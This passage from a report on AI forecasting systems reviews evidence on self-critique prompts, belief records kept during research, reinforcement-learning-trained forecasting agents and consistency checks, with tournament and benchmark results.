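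Such a survey can be misleading. Bots that combined forecasts tended to score lower in the survey, but combining probably helped. When Metaculus tested combining directly on the spring questions, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the smaller ones.

The survey results also changed from one season to the next. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, setting upper and lower limits on forecasts correlated at +0.48 with score among the prize winners of the autumn 2025 tournament. In the spring survey, which also included non-winners, the correlation was −0.03. One autumn winner commented directly on self-criticism, reporting that the model in the bot's final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. This is only one person's impression, but that person had built such a step and done well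 in the tournament.

Not all leading bots include a critique. The public description of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, mentions parallel research, several runs and a check that forecasts obey the platform's rules, but no search for objections. In Cassi's system, another model analyses the reasoning of several others before giving the final forecast. That model could criticise their reasoning, but a high ranking for the whole system doesn't show that this step helped.

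Metaculus has also tried a prompt with built-in criticism in live tournaments. Its automated search for better prompts, which judged them by agreement with human forecasters, had favoured red and blue teaming for GPT-4.1. In the autumn 2025 tournament, however, GPT-4.1 scored lower with the optimised prompt than with the usual one, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71 over about 350 questions, though the published averages come without a margin of error.

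The optimised prompt did better in the spring tournament. A GPT-4.1 bot using an optimised prompt, presumably the same one, came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots with an average score of 6.84, slightly ahead of versions of the newer models GPT-5.2 (6.47) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.20). But the margins of error overlap heavily, and the published top 12 doesn't include GPT-4.1 with the usual prompt, so the live results don't settle whether the optimised prompt helps. Even a clear gain would be hard to attribute to the teaming, because the optimised prompt differs from the usual one in many other ways.

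### Keeping a list of evidence for and against

An experiment in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) comes closer to removing a self-check. Murphy compared an agent that updates a short record after each search with a version that had the same tools but kept no record, averaging five runs of each. The record contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions.

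The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50. The questions came from ForecastBench in October and November 2025.

| Model | Index without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
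| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro came mostly from market questions, where its Brier score improved from about 0.045 without the record to 0.025 with it. The agent could see the market price on these questions, and copying it would have scored about 0.034, so without the record the model's forecasts were less accurate than the prices it was shown.

Listing contrary evidence may have helped, but the record also made the forecasts steadier. The typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on a market question fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. Perhaps writing down a probability after each search kept the latest article from shifting the forecast too much. Murphy suggests that the record may also have led to better searches. Testing a version of the record that kept the probability and open questions but left out the contrary evidence would help separate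 these explanations.

An earlier test shows that removing a component can also stop a model from submitting forecasts. Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast on 82.4% of market runs with the record but only 6.2% without it. If a run failed to submit, it counted as a 50% forecast when there was no record, but could fall back on the last recorded probability when there was one. Murphy left this model out because its large improvement mixed better forecasting with recovery from failures.

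Murphy also tested averaging and recalibration separately. Averaging more runs improved the Brier Index, but statistical recalibration produced no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibrating Metaculus tournament bots did help, so the value of recalibration seems to depend on the system.

Another approach is to have a model review several completed forecasts. AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses a supervisor that examines disagreements between its runs and can search for more information. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the supervisor's forecasts beat a single run in two rounds of ForecastBench. But a simple average of runs usually does too, so the supervisor should be compared with the average. When Murphy tried a similar reviewer in preliminary tests, it did worse than averaging the runs.

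### How forecasts change during research

The two DeepForecaster agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also record their beliefs as they research, which shows how their forecasts changed. On ForecastBench questions, the PPO agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 at its first record to 0.160 at its last, while the GRPO agent's worsened from 0.176 to 0.183 as its confidence rose by about five points.

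The GRPO agent's extra confidence had some basis. If it had been unrelated to the outcomes, it would have worsened the Brier score by roughly 0.023, about three times the actual loss. The agent must have moved its forecasts toward the correct outcome more often than not, but it moved them further than its evidence justified.

More frequent revision doesn't explain the difference between the agents. On another set of questions, the GRPO agent, whose forecasts failed to improve, updated its record 4.2 times per run and wrote about 51,500 tokens, while the PPO agent updated 4.0 times and wrote about 47,100. The comparison is loose because these counts and the forecast results come from different question sets.

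The agents' submitted forecasts scored slightly better than their last records, averaging 0.151 for PPO and 0.176 for GRPO. Both agents could do more research after the last record, which may have improved their forecasts, but the two sets of averages may also cover different runs. If they cover the same runs, the GRPO agent's average score was the same at submission as at its first record.

Criticism played a larger part in training these agents than in their instructions. Another model, GLM-5.2, scored each stage of their research without access to the outcome. It checked whether the agent had considered competing scenarios, separated facts from assumptions, and changed its probability by a reasonable amount. It could give full marks to an agent that kept its forecast unchanged if the research gave no reason to revise it. It penalized agents for inventing a fact or misreading the deadline,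 regardless of the final forecast.

The researchers also trained agents with the same scoring criteria but without belief records.

| Version of the agent | Brier score on ForecastBench |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 |
| PPO, no belief record | 0.197 |
| GRPO, no belief record | 0.179 |
| Belief record, before reinforcement learning | 0.192 |
| Belief record and PPO | 0.151 |
| Belief record and GRPO | 0.176 |

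With PPO, the criticism helped only when the agent also kept a record. In that version, the reviewing model scored each stage separately, which gave the agent more specific feedback. These agents had also first learned from examples of how to keep a record, so the record was not the only difference. With GRPO, the record made almost no difference on these questions.

On 126 further questions from Polymarket, all 26 of the PPO agent's forecasts with at least 90% confidence were right. The original model made a similar share of forecasts at that confidence, but more of them were wrong. This is encouraging evidence that training on criticism can teach a model when to be confident. But the criticism came from another model during training, so the result doesn't show that the agent can criticise itself equally well when it forecasts.

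A correct forecast is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. The researchers checked 150 runs by several advanced agents on 30 Polymarket questions for mistakes such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. The agents picked the right outcome about as often in runs with mistakes as in runs without them. A self-critique could therefore remove real errors without visibly improving accuracy on a small set of questions.

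### Repairing contradictions

A forecasting system can find some of its errors before the outcome is known by comparing its answers to related questions. If it gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least five points and a 20% chance of winning at all, at least one number must be wrong. Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed a set of such tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

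Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when prompted separately, a 40% chance of not happening. A bettor who treated both forecasts as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens and 40 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would spend $1.10 and get back $1, whatever the outcome.

The second answer implies a 60% chance that the event happens, so the natural repair is to average 70% and 60%, giving 65%. By the averaging identity, the repaired forecast has a better Brier score than the mean of the two original scores by

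(0.70 − 0.60)²/4 = 0.0025.

This gain is certain but small. Resolving a 20-point contradiction this way would improve the Brier score by 0.01. For larger groups of related questions, moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, measured by total squared change, also never worsens the total Brier score. Other ways of removing a contradiction have no such guarantee. For example, a system that simply keeps its second answer may discard the better one.

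The average can still be worse than one of the original answers. In the experiment by Pratt and colleagues, rewording questions as their opposites raised PaLM 2's average forecast from 25% to 40%. Averaging the two versions would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.0056 compared with choosing between them at random. But only about a quarter of the events happened, so the original wording may well have scored better than the average.

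Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the kinds of questions where it made these adjustments, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. A model can be consistent but uninformative, for example by assigning 50% to both a question and its opposite. Better models may be both more accurate and more consistent without one causing the other.

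Yuan and colleagues' system for related questions became more accurate, but most of the gain disappeared when its second model was given only the probabilities. Probabilities are enough to detect a contradiction but not to explain it.
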